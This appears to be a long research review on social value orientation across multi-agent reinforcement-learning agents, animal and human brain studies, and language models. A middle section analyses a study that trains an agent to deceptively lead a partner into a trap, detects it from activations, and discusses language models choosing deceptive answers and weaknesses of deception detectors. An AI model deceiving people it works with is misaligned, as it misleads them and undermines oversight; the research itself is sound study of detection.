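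Zhang and colleagues recorded the activity of all 256 units in each network during play and calculated how strongly each unit in one network varied with each unit in the other, producing a 256-by-256 table. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds one weighted mix of units in each network such that the two mixes vary together as much as possible. That pair of mixes is the first shared dimension. Each later dimension is the best pair at right angles to all the earlier ones.

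Suppose each network had only two units, with activity scaled to the same spread. The chaser's first unit has a correlation of 0.6 with both of the explorer's units, and its second unit has no correlation with either. The first shared dimension then pairs the chaser's first unit with an equal mix of the explorer's two units. The covariance between that unit and the mix is 0.85, which is higher than for any single pair of units.

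Some mix of units will always line up by chance, so Zhang and colleagues shifted one recording in time relative to the other by a random amount, and repeated this 10,000 times. They counted a dimension as shared only if it was stronger than in at least 97.5% of the shifted versions, and they stopped counting at the first dimension that failed. If dimensions 1, 2, 3 and 5 passed but dimension 4 failed, the pair had three shared dimensions.

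The networks encoded information about each other when the reward made it useful. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained pairs that earned nothing extra for collisions and couldn't see each other. These pairs had fewer shared dimensions, and activity in their first shared dimension was less closely correlated. Letting them see each other made little difference. The shared dimensions weren't simply a result of two agents making the same moves. A classifier could also identify from a trained chaser's or explorer's activity whether the two were colliding and what the other agent was doing, but not from the activity of the comparison agents.

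A collision is closer to an outcome than anything the other studies decoded. But it is good for the chaser and bad for the explorer, so a network in this game that represents its own success also represents most of its opponent's failure.

The method for finding shared activity can't distinguish sympathy from rivalry, because multiplying all the weights on one side by −1 turns a negative relationship into a positive one. If the chaser's activity rises exactly when the explorer's falls, the two networks share a dimension just as much as if both rose together. The measure differs from self-other overlap, which compares how a single network handles its own situation and someone else's.

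The chasers' activity reflected their partner's behaviour more strongly than the explorers' did, even when Zhang and colleagues changed the sizes of the rewards. The difference seems to come from the role, since a chaser must follow the explorer closely to earn anything from it. Among chasers, those whose action-related activity carried the most information about the explorer also collided with it most, and so did it the most harm.

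Similarly, a Cleanup agent that spends its time harvesting in the orchard among its co-players might represent them better than a more prosocial agent that cleans alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the chaser uses the shared activity. They took its top ten shared dimensions and removed them from the hidden state just before the network chose an action:

activity used for the action = (I − PPᵀ) × hidden state

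The columns of P are the ten directions, and I is the identity matrix. The recurrent network still ran on the full activity, so the chaser kept its memory but could not use these directions when choosing a move. The altered chasers collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away from it. Removing about the same amount of activity along 25 random directions caused no significant drop in collisions, time in view or closeness.

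The experiment shows that the chase depends on something in these ten directions, but not that they carry only social information. A chaser that could no longer steer properly would also do worse on all three measures, and random directions may matter little for steering even if they carry as much activity. It would help to know whether the altered chasers could still explore new squares, which they can do without the explorer.

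In the mouse half of the study, Zhang and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of pairs of mice. They found shared dimensions of activity while the mice interacted, but none while a divider kept them apart. The shared part made up about 30% of the activity of inhibitory neurons and about 5% of that of excitatory neurons. In the inhibitory neurons, it was larger in pairs that spent more time attacking. Fighting mice have to watch each other closely, so this also suggests that shared activity depends more on how closely the animals watch each other than on whether they mean each other well.

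Zhang and colleagues also found shared dimensions in three other games. In one, both agents earned reward for meeting. In another, from the Melting Pot suite, one agent gathered food and the other tried to catch the gatherer. The agents' networks used an LSTM and contrastive predictive coding, like those in the main SVO studies, so the analysis should work on SVO agents too.

The main article reports that shared dimensions appeared in the third game, Coins, but not whether cooperating pairs had more of them than selfish pairs. The answer is hard to predict, because selfish players compete for the same coins and so have to watch each other, while two players who each collect only their own colour can mostly ignore one another.

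### Changing concepts in Clean Up

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* reports concept interventions on agents in a game that SVO researchers also use. The experimenter overwrites a quantity that the network was trained to estimate, such as a teammate's position, and checks whether the agent performs worse.

The changes to an agent's internal representations that hurt its performance can reveal its role. In a game of capture the flag, one agent on the red team performed worse only when the experimenter overwrote its network's representation of the blue attacker or of its own flag, which marked it as a defender. Its teammate performed worse after changes to its representation of either opponent or either flag, as an attacker would. In a cooperative task, both agents relied heavily on which way their teammate was facing.

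In Clean Up, examining the damage from each intervention separately showed that two agents were getting in each other's way, but not how the rest of the group worked together. The dissertation therefore builds a graph that links interventions when their effects on the group's play are related. The strongest link joined two quantities in Agent 1's network, the location of the nearest pollution and the direction Agent 4 was facing. The same link appeared whether the graph used the agents' average reward, the distances between them or the time they spent idle. Agent 1 may have decided where to clean partly based on what Agent 4 was doing.

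Neither quantity measures how many apples Agent 4 was getting, but an experimenter could train the networks to estimate that too, and then overwrite the estimate during play. Suppose a prosocial (75°) agent and a selfish (0°) agent both clean the river, and the experimenter changes both networks' estimates to indicate that a co-player has stopped getting apples, without changing what the networks represent about the river or their own apples. If only the prosocial agent changes how much it cleans, its policy is using the co-player's outcome in a way that the selfish agent's policy is not.

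## Telling honest from deceptive agents by their activations

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) came closer than any of those studies to comparing agents with different orientations. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at the company AE Studio trained the same small network under two rewards. One gave the agent a bonus when its partner got stuck in a trap, and the other did not depend on the partner. The researchers could tell the two agents apart from their activations alone.

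### Leading a follower to the goal or to a trap

The game has a blue agent, a red agent and two landmarks on a flat surface. One landmark is the goal, and both agents earn reward for getting close to it. The other is a trap, which holds the red agent if it gets there. Only the blue agent can tell the landmarks apart, so the red agent learns to follow it. Each sees the other only within a set radius, and they start every episode in view of each other. (A web summary by Carauleanu and colleagues describes a grid world with messages about items instead, which doesn't match the paper.)

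The game is a variant of Physical Deception, which *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) used to test a new training method. In the original, several informed agents face one uninformed adversary and lose reward as the adversary nears the goal. They learn to spread out over all the landmarks so that their positions don't reveal which one is the goal. The single blue agent in this variant can't cover every landmark, but it can lead the red agent into the trap.

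Carauleanu and colleagues trained the blue agent in two ways:

- The honest agent earns reward only for being close to the goal. It goes straight there, and the red agent follows.
- The deceptive agent also earns reward when the red agent is close to the trap. If the red agent is following, it walks to the trap first and goes on to the goal once the red agent is stuck.

The blue agent's policy receives ten numbers. Six give the relative positions of the goal and the two landmarks, two give the red agent's position, and two indicate whether the red agent has reached the trap. The numbers pass through two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the policy outputs a velocity. It has no memory. The critic is a separate network that also receives the red agent's observations and actions during training, so if the policy's hidden layers contain information about the red agent, it isn't there to help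 the critic's forecasts.

### Activations with and without the partner

Carauleanu and colleagues define self-other overlap as the extent to which a model has similar internal representations when it reasons about itself and about others. In the game, they calculate it at steps when the red agent is out of view. The program runs the policy on the real observation and records all 128 hidden activations, which they call "self". It then edits the observation so that the red agent appears to be in view, and runs the policy again to get the "other" activations. The overlap is

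overlap = −mean of (self activation − other activation)²

Suppose there were only four hidden units, with activations of 0.2, 0.9, 0 and 0.5 without the red agent and 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 with it. The activations differ by 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The squares of these differences average 0.13, so the overlap is −0.13. The highest possible overlap is zero, which occurs when the red agent's presence changes none of the activations.

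The names "self" and "other" don't fit this calculation well. The observation in both runs is the blue agent's own, and only the two numbers for the red agent's position differ. Neither run puts the blue agent in the red agent's place, whereas Bussmann and colleagues did swap the robot and the cat. Carauleanu and colleagues object that such methods rely on hand-coded mechanisms, but someone has to hand-code the edited observation here too.

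The formula measures how little the policy's activations change when a partner appears. A first-layer unit responds to the red agent's position only through its two weights on those inputs. If training brought these weights to zero in every unit, the overlap would be perfect, because the red agent's position couldn't affect the policy's activations.

Where the program places the red agent also matters. When the red agent is out of view, its relative position is set to zero, the same value it would have if it stood exactly on top of the blue agent. Placing it very close to the blue agent therefore changes the inputs very little compared with leaving it out of view.

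Raw overlap scores are also comparable between two networks only if their activations are of similar size. With the type of unit in these networks, dividing the first layer's weights and both hidden layers' biases by 10 and multiplying the output weights by 10 would leave the agent's choice of velocities exactly the same. But every hidden activation would be a tenth as large, and the squared differences a hundredth as large. Dividing by how much each network's activations vary in general would correct for the difference in scale.

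### Why overlap might go with honesty

Carauleanu and colleagues take the idea from research on empathy. Some theories hold that people's brain activity is partly the same for their own experiences and for other people's. The paper cites studies that found more of this overlap in extreme altruists and less in people with psychopathic traits, and a study that found altruists less likely to lie when the lie would hurt someone.

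They also argue that reducing the distinction between self and other could make it harder for a model to maintain deceptive representations. They hope overlap is hard to fake, because it comes from inside the network.

The analogy with empathy is weak in this game. The brain studies compare responses to one's own distress or pain with responses to someone else's, but nothing happens to the red agent in either run. The argument about deception fits better, since an agent can lead someone into a trap more easily if it tracks whether they are following. But an agent guiding someone to the goal may need to track this too.

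### How the classification reached 100%

Averaged over enough episodes, the honest agent's overlap was reliably higher:

| Episodes per seed | Accuracy | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100–500 | 94% | 10 |
| 500–1,000 | 100% | 10 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 100% | 1,500 |

The seeds almost certainly varied the evaluation episodes, although "seed" often means a separately trained network. The whole comparison therefore uses one honest network and one deceptive one. Carauleanu and colleagues describe training two baseline agents, at 80 minutes each, and training 1,500 pairs at that rate would have taken their computer about five and a half months.

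With one network of each kind, the accuracy shows only that the two networks' average overlaps differ by more than the noise. Given enough episodes, the same method could probably separate two honest agents that started from different random weights. Even if the reward had no effect on overlap, there would have been a 50% chance that the honest agent had the higher average overlap.

The difference also seems small compared with the variation between episodes. If averaging over 300 episodes gives the right answer 94% of the time, and noise shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, a single episode would give the right answer only about 54% of the time. Averaging over 750 episodes would be right 99% of the time, and with 2,250 the method would almost never fail, which is close to what the table shows.

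Much of this noise probably comes from the random positions of the landmarks. A fair comparison would run both networks on the same recorded episodes, which would remove that noise and a possible bias. If the classification used only steps when the red agent was out of view, those steps came from different situations for the two agents. The honest agent would lose sight of the red agent mainly when the red agent failed to keep up, and the deceptive agent would do so mainly after leaving it in the trap.

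### Which orientations the experiment compares

Under the weighted sum, the honest agent would have an assigned orientation of 0°, because the red agent's outcomes don't affect its reward. The deceptive agent resembles a competitor. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 point to each agent, a trapped red agent gets nothing, and the detour reduces the blue agent's reward by 0.2 points. Leading the red agent to the goal is then worth cos θ + sin θ to the blue agent, and trapping it is worth 0.8 cos θ. Trapping is better only if the blue agent's orientation is below about −11°.

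The match isn't exact. If the trap is near the goal, a red agent beside the trap still earns some reward for being near the goal, and the blue agent still gets its bonus. The penalty in the original game, which grows as the adversary nears the goal, is closer to a negative angle.

The experiment therefore compares a roughly competitive agent with an individualistic one, and includes no prosocial agent. One can work out what a prosocial agent should do in the same game, though:

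| Blue agent | Best plan | Uses the red agent's position | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Lead it to the trap, then go to the goal | Yes | Low |
| Individualistic | Go straight to the goal | No | High |
| Prosocial | Go to the goal, but wait if it falls behind | Yes | Low |

If this is right, the prosocial agent would have a lower overlap than the individualist, and a classifier based on overlap would group it with the deceptive agent. The prediction depends on the red agent sometimes falling behind, because otherwise the prosocial agent has no reason to wait and its overlap could be as high as the individualist's.

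Results from other games suggest the same. In Jiang and colleagues' agents, moving the partner would change the activations of the "hold" units. Yoshida and Man trained an agent that passed food mainly when its partner was low on energy, so its activations must also have depended on the partner's state.

High overlap doesn't rule out hostility either. A blue agent could always walk to the trap first and leave for the goal when its inputs show that the red agent is stuck. It would never need the red agent's position, so its overlap could be perfect. This plan wastes time when nobody is following, but it would still trap a red agent that starts in view and follows.

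### Training an agent for overlap

Carauleanu and colleagues next tried to make the deceptive agent honest by raising its overlap. They trained it for another 10,000 episodes with the deceptive reward still in place, and added this loss:

overlap loss = mean squared difference between self and other activations + mean squared difference between the agent's velocity and the original deceptive agent's velocity

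The second term is meant to preserve the agent's abilities by pulling it toward what the deceptive agent would have done with the same observation. The agent ended up moving much like the honest one, even though the reward and this term might both seem to favour deception.

To measure the change, they counted an action as deceptive if, while the red agent was in view, the blue agent moved toward the trap faster than one threshold and the cosine of the angle between the directions of the goal and the trap was below another. The second condition excludes cases where both landmarks lie in much the same direction. An agent that moves straight toward the goal at a speed of 1 moves toward the trap at a speed equal to that cosine, so it never counts as deceptive if the speed threshold is at least as high as the cosine threshold.

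They repeated the count for a grid of thresholds. At most thresholds, the agent trained for overlap took fewer deceptive actions than the original, and its overall profile was closer to the honest agent's. The count covers only movements, so it doesn't show how often the red agent still ended up in the trap.

The result may have a simple explanation. When the red agent is out of view, the deceptive agent has nobody to mislead and presumably heads for the goal. The program appears to calculate the loss at exactly those steps, so the velocity term would preserve that behavior. The overlap term would make the agent's activations when the red agent is in view resemble those when it is out of view. The agent would then also head for the goal when the red agent is in view, which is the honest behavior in this game.

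In other games, that would be a problem. A driving agent whose activations don't change when another car appears will drive as if the road were empty, and an agent in the poking task that ignored its partner would poke too early. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks require agents to distinguish self from other, and intend the velocity term to preserve that distinction. But if the term works only when the partner is out of view, it can't preserve useful responses to a partner in view.

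An experimenter could test this explanation without any training by replacing the red agent's position with zeros throughout in the original deceptive network's input. If the network then moved as honestly as the agent trained for overlap, hiding the red agent's position would be enough to explain the effect. A second test could use a version of the game in which the blue agent must sometimes wait for the red one. If training for overlap removed the waiting along with the deception, its effect wouldn't be specific to deception. A checklist in *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, includes this kind of check, in which an intervention should change the target behaviour more than closely related ones.

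Carauleanu and colleagues also trained three language models to process prompts about "you" and prompts about "Bob" more similarly. In a scenario where the model could send a burglar to the wrong room, the share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to about 17% in the smallest model, and from 100% to about 9% and 3% in the two larger ones.

### Critiques and a more literal kind of overlap

No one seems to have replicated the game experiment, although Carauleanu and colleagues released their code with an earlier workshop version of the paper. At 80 minutes per network, training ten competitive, ten individualistic and ten prosocial agents would take only about 40 hours. Measuring their overlap would show whether the difference holds across networks and how prosocial agents compare.

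Varying the kind of deception would also help. Anthropic notes in a 2026 post on lie detection in language models that earlier detectors failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also questions what such detectors detect, because training a language model to lie may give it a fixed reflex instead of a deceptive strategy. The blue agent may likewise have learned a profitable route past the trap without representing what the red agent believes.

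In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) call the overlap method "primarily intuition-driven" and note that it depends on correctly identifying which activations represent the self and which represent others. It isn't clear that the two runs of the blue agent's network isolate either kind of activation.

Kuhn and colleagues propose that an agent should use its own networks to model others. In their test, the system starts with the networks of an agent trained to collect food on a 15 × 15 grid. It then observes a different agent that has learned to go to the lower-left edge, along with a decoy that moves at random. The system doesn't receive the other agent's actions or rewards. It adjusts its networks to predict what happens next, assuming that an agent is choosing the actions, and a penalty keeps their weights close to the starting values.

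Kuhn and colleagues tested what the system had learned by letting it play the edge game using the values it had inferred. After 35 episodes it did far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the agent it had watched, so the decoy hadn't misled it much. They didn't compare it with a system that started from random weights, so it is unclear how much the food collector's experience helped.

Similarly, in Yoshida and Man's final experiment, a decoder that had learned from an agent's own internal dynamics could infer another agent's internal state. In both cases, the same network handles the agent's own situation and another agent's, which is closer to what "self-other overlap" suggests than a comparison with and without a partner. However, Kuhn and colleagues describe their current task as purely epistemic, and leave for future work a policy that combines the agent's own aims with those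 it has inferred.

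## Social value orientation in human brain measurements

People are the only agents whose SVO researchers have compared with activity inside the system that makes the choices. Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a slow, indirect sign of neural activity. It measures blocks of tissue a few millimetres wide, each containing a great many neurons, so it is much coarser than reading a network's hidden state.

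Most of the studies are small, and no meta-analysis seems to have pooled the ones that compare people by SVO. The closest work is *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism* (2025), a scoping review of altruism research in general. Studies in that literature repeatedly report the same regions, mainly the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead) and the temporoparietal junction (above and behind the ear), but few followed people over time or observed altruism outside a laboratory.

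### Unequal splits and the amygdala

Haruno and Frith (2009), in *Activity in the amygdala elicited by unfair divisions predicts social value orientation*, scanned the brains of prosocial and individualistic people as they evaluated pairs of rewards for themselves and someone else. In the prosocial people, activity in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, predicted how much each person disliked unequal splits. Giving people a demanding second task didn't change this dislike. Haruno and Frith concluded that automatic emotional processing is central to a prosocial orientation.

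This result is about fairness, so the closest match among trained agents is an inequity-averse agent or one with a 45° target, not a weighted-sum agent.

In a *Life Sciences Reporting Summary* filed with a later paper, Haruno (2017) states that his group and another have reproduced the amygdala result, but he gives no figures. The later study gave 343 students an SVO test, then scanned 59 prosocials and 35 individualists. It excluded the 110 students who fit neither category, so it can't show how competitors or people without a consistent orientation respond.

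Another follow-up, which Frith discussed with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. A demanding second task made prosocials act more prosocially and individualists more individualistically, and activity in the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens (a region involved in reward) followed the same pattern. In a version where people couldn't punish an unfair proposer, the prosocials' response to inequity disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with the first study, where people only evaluated splits. It also suggests testing networks by recording an agent's response to the same unequal outcome when it can do something about it and when it can't.

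The amygdala also responds to things that have nothing to do with fairness. *Neural components of altruistic punishment*, a review, cites work linking amygdala activity to loss aversion and to cooperating with someone who doesn't reciprocate. A strong amygdala response to an unequal split could therefore mean that a person cares about the other player, or that they dread ending up worse off.

The role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in deliberate control, is even harder to interpret. In *Representation of economic preferences in the structure and function of the amygdala* (2016), 33 students played a prisoner's dilemma in a brain scanner. The study linked cooperation to the amygdala in prosocials and to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in people who put themselves first. *Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex regulates default prosociality preference* compared brain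 structure in 168 people. More grey matter in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex went with more prosocial behaviour among people whom all three SVO measures classed as selfish, but with less prosocial behaviour among those consistently classed as prosocial. The proposed explanation is that the region regulates whichever preference a person has by default.

If that is right, pooling the two groups could hide the relationship entirely. The same could happen with agents. If shifting hidden states along some direction makes selfish agents clean more and prosocial agents clean less, the average effect might be zero even though the direction affects cleaning in every network.

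### Values for self and other in the prefrontal cortex

In *Spatial gradient in value representation along the medial prefrontal cortex* (Sul, Tobler and colleagues, 2015), people learned by trial and error which choices benefited themselves or another person. The prize was points that reduced an unpleasant noise, according to Medical Xpress' *Scientists observe altruism and selfishness in brain activity* (2015). Participants valued the other person's welfare, though less than their own.

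Activity in lower parts of the medial prefrontal cortex mostly tracked the value of choices for oneself, while activity in upper parts mostly tracked the value of choices for the other person. The change from one to the other was fairly abrupt in selfish people but more gradual in prosocial people, so the two kinds of value overlapped more in the prosocial group. When choosing for the other person, prosocial people also had stronger coupling between the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, which is involved in reward.

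*An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice* (2012) offers a rival explanation of the layout, in which the division is between the person being chosen for and the person only being kept in mind. Participants chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a partner. Lower parts of the region tracked the values of whoever they were choosing for at the time, and upper parts tracked the values of the other person in the pair. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* (2019) complicates the question further, because it found much more similar coding of value for self and other than most earlier work had.

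An LSTM has no equivalent of this layout, because the order of its units is arbitrary. But a researcher could train one probe for the agent's own future reward and another for its co-players', then measure the angle between the probes' directions. If networks resembled the brains in Sul and colleagues' study, the directions would be closer together in prosocial agents. The two rewards would have to vary independently, or the directions would be close together in any agent. The 2012 study avoided this correlation by pairing people who differed in patience. In one example, the two options differed in value by 15 for the participant on both trials, but for the partner they differed by 5 on the first and 10 on the second. Across the experiment, the correlation between the two people's values was only −0.11.

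Fukuda and colleagues (2019) looked at how a benefit to others comes to influence a decision. According to Neuroscience News' *Deepening our understanding of selfish behavior*, people chose between two options that each paid them a basic reward. One option added a bonus for themselves, and the other a bonus for a charity. The researchers identified three stages:

1. The size of the bonus on offer to others appeared in the right temporoparietal junction and the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.
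2. Its "effective value", meaning how much it actually influenced the person's decision, appeared in the right anterior insula.
3. The final value of the choice appeared in the medial prefrontal cortex.

Going from the first stage to the second is a bit like multiplying a co-player's reward by sin θ. A selfish agent's network might contain only the equivalent of the first stage.

In prosocial people, the stronger route into the medial prefrontal cortex came from the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and this route also dominated when the bonus was for themselves. In individualistic people, the stronger route came from the insula. The study's abstract can be read as pairing the groups and routes the other way round. The direction of flow was inferred by fitting statistical models to the scans, without interrupting either route, so it is weaker evidence than the interventions on driving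 networks.

### Generosity by mistake

Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, argue that a good deal of generosity comes from people choosing the option they value less. They scanned 51 men, each of whom made 180 choices between $50 each for himself and another person and a proposal that gave one of them more than $50 and the other less. On average the men chose generously 21% of the time, with individuals ranging from 0% to 61%.

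In the model, a person adds up noisy evidence about the proposal from moment to moment:

new total = old total + w_self × (own payoff − 50) + w_other × (other's payoff − 50) + noise

The person accepts the proposal if the total reaches an upper barrier and rejects it if the total reaches a lower one. The barriers move closer together over time, so even a close decision ends. Hutcherson and colleagues fitted the model to half of each man's choices and tested it on the other half, where it predicted differences in generosity between the men very well (a correlation of 0.94).

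The average weights were about 0.006 for self and 0.001 for the other person, which corresponds to an SVO angle of roughly 10°. Without noise, someone with these weights would give up a dollar only if the other person gained more than six. The table shows how often noise would lead such a person to be generous anyway. For simplicity, it assumes that the barriers stay at their average starting height.

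| Proposal (self, other) | Generous choice | Value of being generous | Chance of being generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40, $100 | accept | −0.01 | 39% |
| $60, $10 | reject | −0.02 | 28% |
| $40, $60 | accept | −0.05 | 9% |
| $30, $100 | accept | −0.07 | 4% |

By this person's own weights, being generous is the wrong choice in every row.

Mistakes like these can make up a large share of a selfish person's generosity. Suppose someone prefers the selfish option in 90 choices out of 100 and picks the wrong option 10% of the time. They will be generous 9 times by mistake and 9 times on purpose, so half of their generous choices are errors, compared with only 1 of their 82 selfish choices. In the real data, Hutcherson and colleagues estimated that 49% of generous choices and 10% of selfish ones were errors.

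The 49% figure depends on the model including everything the men cared about. The model has no term for fairness, yet rejecting a proposal always led to an equal split. A man who turned down $60 for himself and $40 for the other person because he liked equality would count as making a mistake. The model fit the choices better when its weights could depend on who was ahead. *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action* (2025) uses a similar model with a separate weight for fairness, and lets the weights vary with how needy and deserving the recipient is.

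Hutcherson and colleagues also looked for signs of regret. The computer had a 40% chance of reversing each choice after it was made. If a generous choice was a mistake, its reversal should come as a relief. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where activity tracks how good an outcome is, responded more favourably to reversals of generous choices than to reversals of selfish ones (p = 0.02). The difference was larger in men whose generous choices the model more often classed as errors.

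That fits the theory, but another explanation is possible. The men knew that their partners had been told about the reversals. A man who gave out of a sense of duty might be delighted to keep the money after trying to do the decent thing. The analysis controlled for the amounts each person received, but not for this satisfaction.

Noise can't fully explain prosocial behaviour either. In the ultimatum game that Frith described, a distracting second task made selfish people less generous and prosocial people more generous. If the task had only made people's choices noisier, it should have had the opposite effect on each group.

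The model still gives a good reason not to call an agent prosocial just because it often helps. A trained policy usually samples its actions, so a 0° agent will sometimes help at its own expense. This noise makes selfish agents look more prosocial than they are and altruistic agents look more selfish. Always taking the most probable action removes some of the noise, but not errors in what the network has learned.

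Changing only the other person's payoff avoids this problem. In the table, when the proposal gives the chooser $40, raising the other person's payoff from $60 to $100 increases the chance of a generous choice from 9% to 39%. If the chooser gave the other person's payoff zero weight, the chance would stay the same however noisy the chooser was.

During scanning, generous choices took longer than selfish ones (2.30 seconds against 2.13) and came with more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. Other researchers had interpreted this sort of activity as a sign that giving is rewarding, or that people were restraining selfish impulses. In the model, generous choices take more accumulation for a mostly selfish person. Once Hutcherson and colleagues accounted for that, the difference in activity was no longer significant. An experimenter who compares an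 agent's hidden states on generous and selfish steps should likewise match the steps for how close the decision was.

*Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (2026) reports that people chose more altruistically when a weak alternating current synchronised their frontal and parietal regions. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but the same ambiguity remains, because more generous choices could come from caring more about the other person or from choosing less consistently. The researchers therefore fitted models that separate the weight on others from the consistency of choice.

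### Responses to one's own pain and someone else's

The brain research behind the idea of self-other overlap in networks includes a study of people who had donated a kidney to a stranger. *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Cardinale and Vekaria, 2018) compared 25 donors with 27 similar people who hadn't donated. Participants watched a stranger receive painful pressure on the thumbnail and later received it themselves. Activity in the anterior insula overlapped more between the two situations in donors than in non-donors, both during the pain and during the fearful wait for it.

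Two situations can activate the same region in different ways, so O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues ran a stricter test on the same participants in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (2019). They trained a classifier to tell from a person's activity pattern whether that person was in pain, then used it to tell whether the stranger was in pain. They also trained on the stranger's pain and tested on the participant's own, then averaged the results. The classification worked in both groups, but better in the donors in parts of the insula and some other regions. O'Connell and colleagues acknowledge that the literature is divided, since another study found distinct patterns for felt and observed pain.

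The groups' brain scans differed even though the donors rated the stranger's pain no higher on the questionnaires than the other group did. When the researchers asked everyone to imagine how the stranger felt, the difference between the groups disappeared for pain but not for fear. At least some of the overlap therefore depends on what a person is trying to do while watching.

The second paper isn't an independent replication because both papers use the same people. With groups of this size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting only a large difference, about 0.8 standard deviations. The donors also needed stronger pressure to reach the same level of pain, possibly because they had been through surgery, although adjusting for this didn't change the results. Neither paper reports the donors' SVO. Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, says the researchers caution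 that the findings may not apply to less exceptional altruists.

More overlap doesn't always lead to more help. *The neural mediators of kindness-based meditation* reviews evidence that people who identify too closely with a victim can become absorbed in their own distress and turn away. *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* tested whether people pay to reduce a stranger's pain out of concern or to relieve their own discomfort, and the results favored concern.

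O'Connell and colleagues' method would work well on SVO agents. A researcher could train a probe on an agent's hidden state to detect when the agent is about to gain reward, then apply it to moments when only a co-player is about to gain reward. Each network would get its own probe, so differences in how networks arrange their activations wouldn't matter. With the weighted sum, the probe should transfer best near 45°, where the critic values both players' rewards equally, and poorly at 0° and perhaps at 90°.

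## Language models: measured orientation and the activations behind generosity

Researchers can measure a language model's social value orientation with the same slider questions they give people, and they can overwrite the model's activations while it decides how much money to give away. In the brain studies, researchers measured people's orientations but could do little to change the brain activity behind them.

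### A slider score made of probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Saponara and colleagues used these probabilities to give the slider test to eight models: four from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, two Qwen models, one Llama and one Gemma. They showed each model the six items, with nine numbered divisions per item, and recorded the probability of each number. Six items with nine options make 531,441 possible answer sheets. The probability of a sheet is the product of its six answers' probabilities, and each sheet has a score in degrees. Adding the probabilities of all sheets with the same score gives a probability distribution over angles for each model.

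Multiplying the probabilities of the six answers treats them as independent, but a person's answers tend to be correlated. Only two of the six items separate a consistent individualist, who scores 7.8°, from a consistent prosocial, who scores 37.1°. A population with equal numbers of both would score only at those two angles. A model that is equally likely to give either answer to each of those items would have a quarter of its distribution at each of 7.8°, 16.3°, 28.6° and 37.1°, so half of it would lie at angles that nobody in the population has.

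The type of prompt could greatly change a score. GPT-5.4 looked self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when asked to predict what a participant would choose. On average, a model's slider score had no relation to how it played a game by default.

### Telling a model how prosocial to be

The game was the Centipede Game, in which two players alternate, each choosing to "take" or "pass". The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. When a player takes, the game ends, and that player gets three quarters of the pot while the other gets the rest. If both players pass every time, each gets nothing in the "zero-end" version and 140 points in the "fair-end" version. A selfish player would take on the sixth and last move, so the other player should take on the fifth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the first.

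People play differently. The human data came from *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), in which 164 people played the zero-end version and 162 played the fair-end version. Zero-end games ended most often on the second or third move. In the fair-end version, players took only about 20% of the time at each move, and at that rate about a quarter of games would reach the equal split. People who departed from the selfish strategy tended to have higher slider scores.

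The researchers also fitted an evolutionary model in which players add a share of the other player's payoff to their own. The best-fitting share was 0.1 for the zero-end version and 0.4 for the fair-end version, equivalent to social value orientation angles of about 6° and 22°. The difference probably comes more from the games than from the people playing them.

Saponara and colleagues gave a language model an orientation by putting a person's six slider choices, the resulting score and the score's category in the model's instructions, and telling it to act accordingly. They did this for 56 answer sheets from the human sample and weighted the results by how common each sheet was. They measured error as the average difference between the models' probability of taking and people's probability of taking.

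The average error fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game. The average reduction per model was 25% and 36%, respectively. The best fits had an error of about 0.1.

Most models are still some way from playing like people. A player who flips a coin at every move matched the human data better than six of the eight models in the zero-end game, and better than three of them in the fair-end game. GPT-5.4 Mini fit the human data best in the fair-end game but usually failed a test of whether it understood the rules, so its human-like play may have little to do with working out the payoffs.

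The geometry of SVO gives a stricter check. The table shows the fair-end game. The third column gives the angle above which passing is worth more than taking under the weighted sum, assuming the co-player would take at the next move. The last two columns come from the curves Saponara and colleagues fitted to all eight models together.

| Move | Points if the player takes (self, other) | Pass above | Models take at a score of 8° | Models take at a score of 37° |
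|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 10 | 11° | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 60, 20 | 23° | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 90, 30 | 29° | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 120, 40 | 32° | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 150, 50 | 35° | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 180, 60 | 27° | 54% | 33% |

The threshold rises until the fifth move, then drops because passing on the last move leads to an equal split. The models' rate of taking drops at the same point. In the zero-end game, where passing on the last move leaves both players with nothing, models with higher scores took slightly more often (93% at 37°, against 90% at 8°), so they weren't just matching "prosocial" with "pass".

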